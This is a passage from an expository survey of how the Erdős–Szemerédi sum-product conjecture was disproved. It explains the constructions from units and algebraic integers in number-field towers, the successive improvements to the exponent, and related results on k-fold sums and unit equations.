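Powers of 2 are too sparse, since the first k of them go up to 2^(k−1). Bloom and colleagues replaced them with units of a number field, which are far more plentiful when the degree is large, and replaced the interval with a box of algebraic integers. Let K be a totally real field of degree d with embeddings σ₁, …, σ_d, and choose a whole number X and a number Y.

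- G is the set of units u for which every |σᵢ(u)| lies between e^(−Y) and e^Y.
- P is the set of algebraic integers p for which every σᵢ(p) lies between 0.8X and 1.2X.
- A = GP.

In their main proof, Bloom and colleagues require only that the interval around X be short enough. A margin of 20 per cent is small enough, and the explicit constants below follow from it.

In the field Q(√3), with X = 100 and Y = 1.4, a direct count gives six units in G and 463 algebraic integers in P, such as 100, 93 and 100+5√3. The table compares this example with the model.

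| | Whole numbers | Q(√3) |
|---|---|---|
| G | 1, 2, 4, 8 | ±1, ±(2+√3), ±(2−√3) |
| P | 16 to 31 | 463 algebraic integers with both values between 80 and 120 |
| Size of A | 64 | 2,778 |
| Largest possible number of sums or products | 2,080 | 3,860,031 |
| Upper bound for the sums of A | 465 | about 926,000 |
| Upper bound for the products of A | 952 | 1,074,160 |

The bounds come from the same two observations as before. The six units have only 10 different products, and P has 107,416 pairs. Both values of every element of A are below 448 in size, so the sums lie among the algebraic integers whose values are below 896 in size. In degree 2 the saving is still only a constant factor. A larger saving requires estimates for G and P that hold in every degree.

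For P, the estimate for algebraic integers in a box is enough. At least (X/5)^d/√Δ of them have all their values between −X/5 and X/5, where Δ is the discriminant of K. Adding X to each gives an element of P, so

|P| ≥ (X/5)^d/√Δ.

For G, a similar argument works with the lattice of units, which lies in a flat space H of dimension d−1 and has cells of volume √d·R, where R is the regulator. Consider the part of H inside a d-dimensional cube with sides of length Y. A theorem of Douglas Hensley on slices of cubes implies that its volume is at least Y^(d−1) when the cube is centred at the origin. As with the box of algebraic integers, in some position within H the slice contains at least Y^(d−1)/(√d·R) lattice points. Dividing the corresponding units by one of them gives units in G, and hence

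|G| ≥ Y^(d−1)/(√d·R).

The regulator R needs no separate bound, because it never exceeds the discriminant Δ when d is at least 2. Bloom and colleagues prove this by setting the free parameter to 2 in a textbook inequality for the regulator times the class number, which gives R ≤ 4(π/12)^d·Δ. Controlling regulators in this way had already been useful outside number theory, in constructing dense sphere packings.

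If Δ ≤ C^d for some constant C, and Y is a constant larger than C, then G has at least about (Y/C)^d elements, while multiplying by G increases the volume of the box P by a factor of at most e^(dY). The number of units is therefore at least about a fixed power of this factor, whereas in the model the number of powers of 2 was only about the logarithm of the factor.

### Why different pairs give different elements

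The set A has |G|·|P| elements only if no element arises from two different pairs. Suppose that u₁p₁ = u₂p₂, with u₁ and u₂ in G and p₁ and p₂ in P. Then u₁/u₂ = p₂/p₁. This ratio is a unit because u₁ and u₂ are, and all its values lie between 0.8/1.2 = 2/3 and 1.2/0.8 = 3/2 because of the bounds on P. So it suffices to show that no unit other than 1 has all its values in this range.

Lemma 3.4 of the preprint shows this. Let φ = (1+√5)/2 ≈ 1.618 be the golden ratio, so 1/φ ≈ 0.618. If u is a unit in a totally real field and every |σᵢ(u)| lies strictly between 1/φ and φ, then u is 1 or −1. GPT-5.5 Pro suggested the lemma as a replacement for a more complicated theorem of Andrzej Schinzel.

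The proof considers the number

α = u² + u⁻² − 2 = (u − 1/u)².

Since u is a unit, both u and 1/u are algebraic integers, and so α is one too. Its value under σᵢ is (t − 1/t)², where t = σᵢ(u) is a real number. This is a square of a real number, so it cannot be negative. It is also less than 1, because t − 1/t is exactly 1 at t = φ and exactly −1 at t = 1/φ, and lies between these for t in between. (Replacing t with −t does not change the square.)

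So all d values of α are at least 0 and less than 1. If α were not 0, none of its values would be 0, and their product would lie strictly between 0 and 1. But that product is the norm of α, which is a whole number. Therefore α = 0, so u = 1/u, which gives u² = 1, and u is 1 or −1.

The golden ratio is a unit in Q(√5) whose values have size φ and 1/φ, so the lemma would fail if it included the endpoints. For this unit, α equals 1. The proof also needs the field to be totally real, since the square of a non-real number can be negative or non-real.

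For A, the interval from 2/3 to 3/2 lies between 0.618 and 1.618, so u₁/u₂ is 1 or −1. It cannot be −1, because all the values of p₂/p₁ are positive. So u₁ = u₂ and therefore p₁ = p₂, which gives |A| = |G|·|P|. The corresponding fact in the whole-number model was that P spans less than a factor of 2, which is the ratio between neighbouring elements of G.

The lemma also prevents units from crowding together. If u and v are units with u ≠ ±v, it applies to u/v, so the logarithms of their sizes differ by at least log φ ≈ 0.48 under some embedding. Placing small non-overlapping cubes around the points of the unit lattice then gives an upper bound to match the lower one,

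|G| ≤ 10(5Y+1)^(d−1).

This holds for every Y ≥ 1, and the next step applies it with 2Y in place of Y.

### Few products

Every product of two elements of A has the form (u₁u₂)(p₁p₂), so |AA| is at most |GG|·|PP|. The proof uses only the trivial bound |PP| ≤ |P|², so all the improvement on the trivial bound |AA| ≤ |A|² comes from coincidences among the products of units u₁u₂.

The logarithms for an element of GG lie between −2Y and 2Y, so the upper bound for units gives

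|GG| ≤ 10(10Y+1)^(d−1) ≤ 10(11Y)^(d−1).

G, meanwhile, has at least Y^(d−1)/(√d·C^d) elements, so the number of pairs in G grows roughly like Y^(2d) while the number of their products grows only like Y^d. Dividing by |A|² = |G|²·|P|² cancels P and leaves

|AA|/|A|² ≤ |GG|/|G|² ≤ 10d·C^(2d)·(11/Y)^(d−1).

The constant C may be large, but it does not depend on Y. If Y = 44C², the right side becomes 40d·C²/4^d. For all sufficiently large d, 2^d exceeds 40d·C², so the right side is less than 1/2^d, which is the bound on products in Theorem 1.2.

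A larger Y would improve the saving, but any constant factor above 1 per dimension is enough to disprove the conjecture, and the bound on the sums is much more sensitive to Y.

### Few sums

For the sums, the proof uses nothing about A except the size of its elements. An element of A is a unit with values of size at most e^Y times an algebraic integer with values of at most 1.2X. Its own values have size at most 1.2X·e^Y, and those of a sum of two such elements have size at most 2.4X·e^Y. Sums of algebraic integers are again algebraic integers. At most (2Z+1)^d algebraic integers have all their values between −Z and Z, and hence

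|A+A| ≤ (4.8X·e^Y + 1)^d ≤ (5X·e^Y)^d.

A itself has at least as many elements as P, and therefore at least (X/(5√C))^d of them. Dividing one bound by the other removes X:

|A+A| ≤ D^d · |A|, where D = 25√C·e^Y.

Multiplying by units loses a factor of e^Y per dimension here, which is enormous compared with the factor of 2 per dimension that the products gain. The proof still works because the two savings do not need to balance. Increasing X makes P, and with it A, as large as one likes without changing D, so D^d can become an arbitrarily small power of |A|.

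The same comparison explains why the units alone are not enough. G has few products, but its sums are only known to lie in a box of algebraic integers with sides of about 4e^Y. The trivial bound on the number of sums is |G|^2, which is at most about (5Y)^(2d). For large Y this is far less than e^(dY), so the box gives a worse bound than the trivial one. The elements of P alone have few sums, but nothing in the argument makes their products coincide.

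### The order of the choices

The constants have to come in a particular order, because each depends on the ones before it:

1. The sequence of fields determines C, the bound on the root discriminant.
2. Y depends only on C. It must be large enough for the units to outweigh all the losses of the form C^d and 11^d in the bound on the products.
3. X depends on Y, since A must be large enough to make D^d a small power of |A|.
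4. Finally, with X and Y fixed, the degree d goes to infinity along the sequence.

Only the last step produces infinitely many sets. The upper and lower bounds for |A| are both exponential in the degree d, so d is proportional to log|A|. By the calculation at the start of this section, a saving of 2^d is then a fixed power of |A|.

The method gives much less if the field is fixed and Y grows instead. The saving on products is then roughly a constant times Y^(d−1). But X has to be at least about e^Y to keep the number of sums below |A|², so log|A| grows in proportion to Y. The saving is therefore a power of log|A|, as in the whole-number model, and does not change the exponent. This is consistent with the remark by Bloom and colleagues that the conjecture may still hold in number fields of bounded degree.

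The best known value of C for totally real fields is about 858, so Y = 44C² is about 32 million and D is larger than e^(32,000,000). Since X = D² in Theorem 1.2, the number of elements in even the smallest sets covered by the estimates has more than 800 million digits. The resulting c is below 10^(−8). A more careful calculation by Bloom and colleagues gives c = 8.7 × 10^(−7).

### What fails when the discriminant grows faster

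The discriminant enters the proof twice. It limits how many algebraic integers a box must contain and, through the regulator, how many units. Suppose that the root discriminant is some number ρ that may grow with d. The bound on the products is useful only if Y is larger than about 11ρ². The bound on the sums is useful only if A has more than e^(dY) elements. And the saving on the products is never more than a factor of Y^d. As a power of |A|, this saving has an exponent of at most

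log(Y^d)/log(e^(dY)) = (log Y)/Y.

For a fixed Y this is a small positive constant. If ρ grows, Y has to grow with it, and the exponent tends to 0.

Suppose, for example, that the discriminant grows like d^d, so that ρ = d. The estimate then guarantees only (X/√d)^d algebraic integers in a box with values between −X and X, so for a fixed X it guarantees nothing once d exceeds X². Letting X grow repairs this, but Y has to be at least about 11d², so the set needs more than e^(11d³) elements, and the exponent of the saving is at most log(11d²)/(11d²). This is about 0.0001 for d = 100 and about 0.0000015 for d = 1,000. There would still be fewer than |A|² products, but no fixed c would work for all the sets.

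The most familiar totally real fields of large degree show this kind of growth. For a prime p, the number 2cos(2π/p) generates a totally real field of degree d = (p−1)/2, whose root discriminant is close to p, or about 2d, when p is large. Root discriminants are also unbounded in the related fields generated by roots of unity whose order is a power of a fixed prime, as Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna (2019) note in *Cutting towers of number fields*.

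The discriminant also cannot grow more slowly than exponentially. Hermann Minkowski proved in 1891 that the root discriminants of totally real fields cannot stay below about 7.3 as the degree grows. Later work by Andrew Odlyzko and Jean-Pierre Serre raised this bound to 60.8, or to 215.3 under the generalised Riemann hypothesis, according to *Tamely Ramified Towers and Discriminant Bounds for Number Fields—II* (Hajir and Maire, 2002). *Enumeration of totally real number fields of bounded root discriminant* (Voight, 2008) lists exactly 1,229 totally real fields with root discriminant at most 14, all of degree 9 or less. A bound of the form C^d is therefore the best possible, and C must be fairly large.

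### Martinet's towers

The fields that the proof needs had been available since Martinet published totally real towers with root discriminant below 1058.6 in *Tours de corps de classes et estimations de discriminants* (1978). These towers enlarge a field without ramification, which means that no prime ideal of the smaller field acquires a repeated factor in the larger one. An unramified extension that multiplies the degree by m changes the discriminant from Δ to Δ^m. The root discriminant of a field of degree n is the nth root of its discriminant. It stays the same in the extension because (Δ^m)^(1/(mn)) = Δ^(1/n).

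Q(√10) gives a small example. Its discriminant is 40, so its root discriminant is √40 ≈ 6.32. Adding √2 also adds √5, since √10 = √2·√5, and gives a totally real field of degree 4. This field has discriminant 1,600 = 40², so its root discriminant is still √40. Adding √2 to Q(√3) instead doubles the root discriminant, because that extension ramifies at 2.

Class field theory determines when such extensions exist. Every number field has a largest unramified extension with a commutative symmetry group, called the Hilbert class field, whose degree over the original field is that field's class number. The definition also requires real embeddings to stay real, so the Hilbert class field of a totally real field is totally real. Q(√10) has class number 2, and its Hilbert class field is the field of degree 4 above. Taking the Hilbert class field of each new field in turn produces a class field tower.

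The tower over Q(√10) ends after one step, because the field of degree 4 has class number 1. But Golod and Shafarevich proved in 1964 that some towers never end. Their criterion implies that a tower is infinite whenever the class group of the starting field needs enough generators. An infinite tower over a totally real field gives fields of arbitrarily large degree, all with the same root discriminant as the starting field, written C in the disproof.

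The starting field's class group has to be large enough for the criterion to apply, and its root discriminant should be small. Letting many primes ramify in the field makes the class group large but also raises the discriminant. Hajir and Maire began with a totally real field of degree 6 and added the square root of an element divisible by exactly 15 primes. This gave a totally real field of degree 12 with root discriminant 770.6, whose class group needs at least nine generators of even order.

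This falls just short of the criterion for an infinite unramified tower. Hajir and Maire expected the tower to be infinite but could not prove it, so they allowed one further prime, of norm 13, to ramify. That made the criterion apply but raised the bound on the root discriminant to 954.3. Hajir and colleagues later showed that the tower remains infinite when this prime is allowed to ramify only to order 2, which lowers the bound to 857.57. Bloom and colleagues use this value in their numerical estimate. Any infinite tower of totally real fields with a bounded root discriminant, including Martinet's original towers, would have been enough to prove that some c > 0 exists.

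### From the number field to the real line

So far A is a set of algebraic integers in an abstract field, and each element has d real values. Applying any one of the embeddings, say σ₁, to every element of A gives a set of real numbers. This leaves the numbers of elements, sums and products unchanged, as it does for any finite set in a totally real field.

The other d−1 embeddings do not appear in the final set, but the proof needed them to count it. All elements of σ₁(A) lie between −1.2X·e^Y and 1.2X·e^Y. X and Y are constants, so this interval stays the same length as d increases, while the number of elements in it grows exponentially. Some of them must therefore be extremely close together. The bound under σ₁ alone would allow the sums to take a huge number of different values. The other embeddings limit that number because any two different sums that are close under σ₁ are at least 1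 apart under some other embedding, and the sums lie in an interval of the same fixed length under every embedding.

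## How far below the conjectured exponent the sets go

Bloom and colleagues calculated a saving of c = 0.00000087, which means there are arbitrarily large sets A of real numbers for which A+A and AA both have at most |A|^1.99999913 elements. They did not try to optimise c, and within five months other constructions had increased it almost 50,000-fold.

In all these constructions, c is the logarithm of the saving per dimension divided by the logarithm of |A| per dimension, so c is larger when the saving is larger or the set is smaller.

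### Where 0.00000087 comes from

The totally real fields behind the estimate have root discriminant at most 857.57, a number often called Martinet's constant. The regulator is then at most 224.55^d, so the set G of units has at least (Y/224.55)^d elements, if we ignore factors that do not matter in high degree. Its product set GG has at most (8.32Y)^d. Dividing |GG| by |G|² gives

|AA| ≤ (419,531/Y)^d · |A|².

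Nothing is saved until Y exceeds 419,531. Increasing it further saves more, but X has to keep pace with e^Y, so the logarithm of |A| grows by about Y per dimension, and

c ≈ log(Y/419,531)/Y.

This is 8.3 × 10^(−7) if Y is twice 419,531, and 5.5 × 10^(−7) if Y is ten times 419,531. It is largest when Y is e times 419,531, so Bloom and colleagues take Y = 1,140,402, with X equal to e^Y rounded down. The number of products is then smaller than |A|² by a factor of e per dimension. The number of sums is smaller than |A|² by a factor of about 340 per dimension, so the products determine c.

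Discarding surplus elements of G and P leaves a set of about (0.000035·XY)^d elements. The logarithm of its size is 1,140,406 per dimension and the logarithm of the saving is 1, so c = 1/1,140,406, or 0.00000087 rounded down.

Nobody could write out such a set. The number of its elements has about 495,000 digits for each unit of degree, and the tower behind the constant 857.57 starts at degree 12, where the number already has almost 6 million digits. By comparison, the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80 digits. Staying in a single field does not get around this, because *The sum-product conjecture holds for fixed-field lattice product constructions* (2026) shows that sets of this kind obey the conjecture as long as the field does not change.

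### A better count of the units

Althoefer (2026) made the first improvement on 28 May. *A Checked Improvement of the Numerical Constant in Section 5*, a note written with GPT-5.5 Thinking, keeps the same sets and raises c to 0.0007. Most of the gain comes from a tighter bound on GG. Bloom and colleagues had compared an upper bound for GG with a lower bound for G, which differ by a factor of almost 1,900 in every dimension. In fact, GG is at most 5^(d−1) times as large as G.

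The proof uses the lattice of units, where G corresponds to the points in a box and GG to points in a box twice as wide. From the wider box, we pick as many lattice points as possible such that no two differ by a point of the original box. We then put a box of half the original width around each. These small boxes do not overlap, and they all fit into a box 5/2 times the original width, so there are at most 5^(d−1) of them. Every lattice point in the wider box differs from one of the picked points by a point of the original box, since otherwise we could have picked it too. So the wider box has at most 5^(d−1) times as many lattice points as the original, however dense the lattice is.

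Althoefer also sharpened the bound on the regulator from 224.55^d to 103^d by changing the free parameter in a textbook inequality from 2, the value Bloom and colleagues had used, to about 1.372. Together the two changes replace 419,531 with 5 × 103 = 515. The best Y is then around 1,400, and the number of elements has about 620 digits per degree. *Sum-product exponent for the reals*, a page that tracks the bounds, lists the fully optimised exponent from this calculation as 1.999281.

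*A counterexample to the Erdős–Szemerédi n^(2−ε) sum–product bound over R*, a write-up hosted by Anthropic, uses the same covering argument and gets c = 0.00001. Its tower starts from Q(√111,546,435), where 111,546,435 is the product of the primes from 3 to 23. The root discriminant is about 21,124, some 25 times Martinet's constant, yet the saving is more than eleven times the one Bloom and colleagues calculated. The difference shows how much their bound on GG had reduced their saving. The first set in this family has about e^(2,400,000) elements, a number with roughly a million digits.

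Totally real fields with smaller root discriminants would not take this approach much further. The root discriminants cannot stay below 60.8 as the degree grows, and even at 60.8, Althoefer's estimates would give a c of only about 0.005.

### The current record

In October 2026 Zhang and colleagues reached the exponent 1.95835 (c = 0.04165), the current record. Their set is still a multiplicative set times a box of algebraic integers, but they changed the fields and added many elements to the multiplicative set.

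The fields no longer have to be totally real, because a set needs only one real embedding to end up on the real line. Fields that also have complex embeddings can have much smaller root discriminants. The construction starts from a field of degree 10 that Hajir and Maire had studied, whose root discriminant is just under 84.376. Neither this field nor any field in the tower above it has a real embedding, but each field in the tower, viewed inside the complex numbers, contains a subfield of half its degree that consists of real numbers. Zhang and colleagues work in these subfields, whose root discriminants are no larger than those of the fields containing them.

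This has a price, because each pair of complex embeddings removes one dimension from the lattice of units. In the worst case only about d/2 dimensions remain. The golden-ratio lemma also fails, since it relied on squares being positive. Zhang and colleagues replace it with a similar argument. If two products u₁p₁ and u₂p₂ are equal, then w = p₁/p₂ is a unit, and

w + 1/w − 2 = (w−1)²/w

is an algebraic integer. Suppose that all values of the elements of P lie within a distance rX of X in the complex plane. Then the values of this algebraic integer have size at most 4r²/(1−r²), which is less than 1 when r is below 1/√5 ≈ 0.4472. A nonzero algebraic integer cannot have all its values that small, so w = 1. They take r = 0.44721359.

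#### Adding small primes

Bloom and colleagues had dropped small split primes from their proof but expected an optimised version to bring them back. Zhang and colleagues do something close to this. Besides units, which have no prime factors, their multiplicative set contains elements whose prime factors all come from a fixed list of prime ideals of small norm (the norm of a prime ideal is the number of possible remainders on division by it). Describing such an element requires the exponent of each prime ideal on the list as well as the logarithms of the element's values, so each prime ideal adds one dimension to the multiplicative lattice. Exponents add when elements are multiplied, so products coincide often, as they did for the numbers with many prime factors that Erdős and Szemerédi used in 1983.

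Prime factors also make the elements larger, which is bad for the sums, so the exponents need a limit. For prime ideals of norm W, the average exponent may be at most 1/(W^0.04165 − 1), which is almost 12 for norm 7 and about 1 for norm 16 million. Including a prime ideal is worthwhile if W^0.04165 is less than 2, which holds for norms up to about 16.9 million. A field with many small prime ideals also tends to have a larger class number and regulator, and so fewer usable elements. Zhang and colleagues show that the gain outweighs this loss at every norm.

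They also reduce the factor per dimension in the bound on products from 5 to 2. They place the region that defines the multiplicative set where it contains the most lattice points. The sum of any two of these points lies in a region twice as wide. In dimension k, the lattice points of the wider region fall into 2^k classes according to the parity of their coordinates. Subtracting one point of a class from every point in it and halving the results gives lattice points in a shifted copy of the original region, which contains no more lattice points than the original. So there are at most 2^k times as many sums as points.

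The box P has to avoid every prime ideal on the list. Otherwise a prime factor could move from one half of the product to the other, and different pairs would give the same element. Nobody knows how evenly the algebraic integers in a box of fixed width are spread over the possible remainders when the degree is very high. Zhang and colleagues instead prove that, after a suitable shift, at least a fraction 2^(-m) of the elements avoid all m prime ideals on the list. They make up for the lost elements by taking a larger X.

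#### Keeping the primes small

All of this requires enough prime ideals of small norm in every field of the tower. Going up the tower, a prime ideal of norm q splits into prime ideals of norm q^f, where f is the order of its Frobenius element in the tower's symmetry group. There are 1/f times as many of them as if the ideal had split completely, so a larger f leaves fewer ideals, each of larger norm.

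Using a method of Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna, Zhang and colleagues force f to divide 4, 8 or 32 for all prime ideals below a cutoff of 16,800,001. Each condition of this kind is an extra relation in the symmetry group, and too many relations could make the tower finite. By the criterion of Golod and Shafarevich, the tower is infinite if

1 − 7t + 12t² + 3t⁴ + 20t⁸ + 168,000,010·t³²

is negative for some t between 0 and 1. The terms up to t² belong to the original tower, and a condition that f divides n adds t^n. At t = 0.28 the total is about −0.0000047. The 168 million conditions at the end add only 0.0000000003 to it, because t³² is so tiny, whereas a single further condition with n = 8 would add 0.00004 and make the total positive.

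#### Counting the sums and certifying the result

For the sums, Bloom and colleagues had placed a cube of side 1 around each lattice point, but larger regions are possible. The absolute values of a nonzero algebraic integer's d coordinates have a product of at least 1, so their average is also at least 1, by the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means. Copies of the region where the absolute values of the coordinates add up to less than d/2 therefore cannot overlap when placed around different lattice points. In a totally real field, this region has about e^d times the volume of the cube, so fewer copies fit into a given space, which gives a smaller upper bound on the number of sums.

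The exponent 1.95835 then follows from several numerical inequalities. To rule out rounding errors, the calculation replaces each number by an interval with rational endpoints, rounding the lower end down and the upper end up to a multiple of 10^(−32). Logarithms and constants such as π are computed from series with explicit error bounds. An inequality counts as proved only if it holds at the least favourable ends of the intervals.

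The proportion of embeddings that are real in the limit is unknown, but it lies between 0 and 3/5. The margin by which the construction beats 1.95835 has a lower bound that is a concave function of this proportion, so it is enough to check that the bound is positive at 0 and at 3/5.

Zhang and colleagues do not claim that the exponent is optimal. They mention the factor of 2 that each prime ideal introduces into the bound on products as a possible place to improve the exponent.

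| Source | Exponent | c | Digits of \|A\| needed to save a factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom and colleagues | 1.99999913 | 0.00000087 | 1,150,000 |
| Write-up hosted by Anthropic | 1.99999 | 0.00001 | 100,000 |
| Althoefer | 1.9993 | 0.0007 | 1,430 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 1.95835 | 0.04165 | 24 |

### Fewer sums, more products

These exponents come from balancing the number of sums against the number of products. Raising X instead gives the sets in Corollary 1.3 of Bloom and colleagues, which have at most |A|^(1+ε) sums and at most |A|^(2−cε) products.

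The record construction gives a value for this c. Its sets have at most |A|^(1+0.95835) sums and at most |A|^(2−0.04165) products. Raising X enlarges A without changing the excess of sums or the saving on products per dimension. Both 0.95835 and 0.04165 therefore shrink by the same factor, so c can be 0.04165/0.95835, or about 0.043.

Solymosi's inequality limits the saving in the exponent to 2ε. For ε = 0.01, the construction gives sets with at most |A|^1.01 sums and about |A|^1.9996 products. No large set with so few sums can have fewer than about |A|^1.98 products. The best possible saving is therefore between 0.043ε and 2ε.

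The newer lower bounds do not help here. The record exponent 135/101 comes from the inequality |AA|^204·|A+A|^301 ≥ |A|^(675−o(1)), which Zhang and colleagues proved in September. For sets with few sums, this inequality is weaker than Solymosi's until A+A has more than about |A|^1.318 elements.

### The remaining gap

The lower bound on the exponent, without any condition on the sums, is 1.3366, so lowering the upper bound from 2 to 1.95835 has closed about 6 per cent of the gap. In some function fields, Bloom and colleagues had already lowered the upper bound to 1.906. Mathematicians have not ruled out a set A of real numbers with about |A|^1.34 sums and about |A|^1.34 products.

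## Repeated sums and products, and equations in units

Erdős expected the same pattern when one adds or multiplies more than two numbers. For a whole number k ≥ 2, let kA be the set of all sums of k elements of A, and let A^(k) be the set of all products of k elements, with repetition allowed. Neither can have more than |A|^k elements. In his 1977 paper Erdős conjectured that for every k and every ε > 0, all large enough sets A of integers satisfy

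max(|kA|, |A^(k)|) ≥ |A|^(k−ε).

In 1983 he and Szemerédi asked for the same in the real numbers.

For real numbers, the disproof for k = 2 also disproves the conjecture for every larger k. Each element of kA is the sum of an element of A+A and k−2 elements of A, so |kA| is at most |A+A|·|A|^(k−2), and the same holds for products. A set with at most |A|^(2−c) pairwise sums and products therefore has at most |A|^(k−c) k-fold sums and products. Splitting the k elements into pairs improves this bound slightly. For even k, the current record sets have at most |A|^(0.98k) sums and products of k elements.

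That exponent is still proportional to k. Theorem 1.4 of Bloom and colleagues replaces it with one that grows more slowly than any power of k. For some constant C and every k ≥ 3, there are arbitrarily large sets A of real numbers with

max(|kA|, |A^(k)|) ≤ |A|^(C·log k/log log k).

### A box of units is enough

The sets in this theorem are simpler than the ones that disprove the sum-product conjecture, because A is the box G of units without the second factor P. For sums of two units, the box of algebraic integers that contains them gave a worse bound than the trivial |G|². With k summands, the trivial bound rises to |G|^k, while the box is only k/2 times as wide as it was for two, so the box gives the better bound when k is large.

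Two containments prove the theorem:

- **Products.** The logarithms for a unit in A lie between −Y and Y, so those for a product of k such units lie between −kY and kY. The earlier count of units in a box, with kY in place of Y, gives at most 10(5kY+1)^(d−1) products.
- **Sums.** The values of a unit in A have size at most e^Y, so those of a sum of k such units have size at most ke^Y. There are at most (2ke^Y+1)^d algebraic integers within that bound.

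A itself has about Y^d elements, up to a constant factor per dimension. Comparing logarithms, and ignoring constants, we find that the number of sums is at most |A| raised to the power

(log k + Y)/log Y.

For products the exponent is only (log k + log Y)/log Y. Increasing Y up to log k at most doubles the numerator for the sums, and it also increases the denominator. Beyond log k, the numerator grows much faster than the denominator. With Y = log k, the exponent for the sums is 2·log k/log log k, which is the bound in the theorem. As before, Y and k stay fixed while the degree d goes to infinity.

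For k = 1,000,000, Erdős's conjecture would give an exponent close to 1,000,000, and log k/log log k is about 5.3. But Bloom and colleagues do not specify C, and their argument does not give a small one. In the fields with root discriminant at most 857.57, the best regulator bound from the previous section guarantees about (Y/103)^d units. The exponent for sums of a million units is then

(log 2,000,000 + Y)/log(Y/103),

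which is smallest when Y is about 294, and its value there is also about 294. With these constants, the box of units beats the trivial exponent k only from about k = 290. The growth rate log k/log log k becomes visible much later still, when k has well over 100 digits.

The best Y depends on k, so the sets differ for each k. The second half of Theorem 1.4 keeps Y fixed and lets k vary. For every ε between 0 and 1, there are arbitrarily large sets A for which the exponent is at most C^(1/ε) + ε·log k for all k ≥ 3 at once.

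### The exponent still has to grow

Could the exponent stay below some fixed number for every k? For integers, Jean Bourgain and Mei-Chu Chang had ruled this out in 2004. For real numbers it was a major open problem until 2023, when two papers together settled it. In August, Mudgal (2023), in *An Elekes-Rónyai theorem for sets with few products*, deduced the result from a conjecture known as weak polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa. In November, Gowers, Green and colleagues (2023), in *On a conjecture of Marton*, proved a theorem that implies this conjecture. Bloom and colleagues state the consequence as

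max(|kA|, |A^(k)|) ≥ |A|^((log k)^c)

for every finite set A of real numbers, every k ≥ 3 and some constant c > 0.

The conjecture is about sets with few products, or few sums in its original form. A multiplicative group of rank r consists of all products of whole-number powers of r independent numbers. For example, the numbers 2^a·3^b form a group of rank 2. If a set B of positive numbers has at most K|B| products, then at least |B|/K^C of its elements lie in a group of rank at most C·log K, for some constant C.

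To use this, Mudgal fixes a target exponent s and supposes that a set A of positive numbers has at most |A|^s products of 2^l elements. The argument then shows that A has almost |A|^s sums of s elements:

1. Consider the sets A, A^(2), A^(4) and so on up to A^(2^l). Their sizes grow by a factor of less than |A|^s over l steps, so some step multiplies the size by less than |A|^(s/l).
2. Let B be the set just before that step. It has few products, so a large part of it lies in a group whose rank is at most a constant times (s/l)·log|A|.
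3. B contains a multiple of A. It follows that most of A, in the sense of at least |A|^(1−δ) elements for a small δ, also lies in a group of about this rank.
4. In a group of such small rank, only a few choices of s elements can have the same sum, so there are nearly as many sums as choices.

Mudgal takes l to be of order s^8. The number of factors is 2^l, so the exponent this proof guarantees grows like the eighth root of the logarithm of that number.

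The same ingredients show that a real set with very few products has almost the maximum number of sums. If |AA| is at most |A|^(1+ε), then |A+A| is at least |A|^(2−Cε) for some constant C. When this problem was still open, Dömötör Pálvölgyi and Dmitrii Zhelezov, who later co-wrote the disproof with three others, remarked in *Query complexity and the polynomial Freiman-Ruzsa conjecture* (2020) that solving it for real numbers would require ruling out sets of units in a number field of very large degree. Such sets turned out not to be counterexamples to this bound on sums, but they do refute Erdős's k-fold conjecture.

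For sets of real numbers, the best possible exponent lies between (log k)^c and C·log k/log log k. Bloom and colleagues think the upper bound has the right form, because a lower bound of that form is already known for integers. To prove such a lower bound for real numbers, they would need a better version of step 4.

### Sums equal to 1 in a multiplicative group

Step 4 depends on counting the solutions of

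x₁ + x₂ + … + x_k = 1,

where all the unknowns belong to one multiplicative group. In the group of numbers 2^a·3^b, the equation x+y = 1 has only seven solutions, namely 1/2+1/2 and, in either order, 1/3+2/3, 1/4+3/4 and 1/9+8/9. If a group contains −1, there are infinitely many uninteresting solutions with three unknowns, such as x+(−x)+1 = 1. Mathematicians therefore count only non-degenerate solutions, in which no selection of the terms adds up to 0.

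In 2002 Evertse, Schlickewei and Schmidt, in *Linear equations in variables which lie in a multiplicative group*, proved an upper bound that depends only on the number of unknowns and the rank. For a group of rank d it is

exp((6k)^(3k)·(kd+1)).

Francesco Amoroso and Evelina Viada later reduced the dependence on k. *Systems of equations with elements of finitely generated groups* (2026) uses their bound, which becomes (8k)^(4k⁴(k+kd+1)) in this setting.

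These bounds also explain why the degree of the field has to grow in the k-fold construction. In a single field, the rank of the unit group is fixed, so the number of non-degenerate ways to write a nonzero number as a sum of k units is bounded regardless of the box's size. The number of k-fold sums of a box A of units is therefore at least a fixed fraction of |A|^k. For k = 2, *The sum-product conjecture holds for fixed-field lattice product constructions* gives the exact fraction, which tends to 1/2 as the box grows.

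Both upper bounds are exponential in the rank d, but there was reason to hope for a smaller bound. In 1988, Erdős, Cameron Stewart and Robert Tijdeman used groups of rational numbers to construct examples with many solutions for k = 2. The best examples for more unknowns extend this construction and have at least exp(c·(d/log d)^(1−1/k)) solutions, where c depends on k. Evertse and colleagues mention a conjecture that the number of solutions is at most about exp(c·d^(k/(k+1))), which is less than exponential in d.

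Theorem 6.2 of Bloom and colleagues refutes this for real numbers when k is large, using the box of units and the pigeonhole principle. Let A now be the positive half of the box. There are |A|^k ways to choose k elements in order, but their sums can take at most (2ke^Y+1)^d values. Some number x must therefore be the sum of at least

|A|^k/(2ke^Y+1)^d

of these choices. Dividing a₁+…+a_k = x by x gives a solution of the equation, with unknowns a₁/x, …, a_k/x. They all lie in the group generated by the units and x. The units have rank d−1, so this group has rank at most d. And since all the terms are positive, no selection of them can add up to 0.

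Per dimension, the number of solutions is at least about Y^k/(ke^Y), apart from a factor of the form c^k. This is largest when Y = k. The factor k^k then outweighs e^k and c^k once k is large enough, and the equation has at least

exp((k·log k/C)·d)

non-degenerate solutions for some constant C. Theorem 1.5, the version in the introduction to the preprint, has (Ck)^(kd) with C > 1 instead, which is slightly more than this proof gives.

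So the linear dependence on d in the exponent of the upper bound is the best possible for groups of real numbers, at least when k is large. With the constants used above for sums of a million units, about 290 unknowns are enough to refute the conjecture. The conjectured power of d was then 290/291, so this argument refutes the conjecture only for values of k where the conjectured dependence on d was already close to linear. The conjecture could still hold for small k, or for groups of rational numbers.

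The dependence on k is still far from settled. For k = 1,000 and large d, the pigeonhole argument gives at least about e^(1,265d) solutions, while Amoroso and Viada's upper bound is about e^(4×10^16 d).

### When every term is a unit

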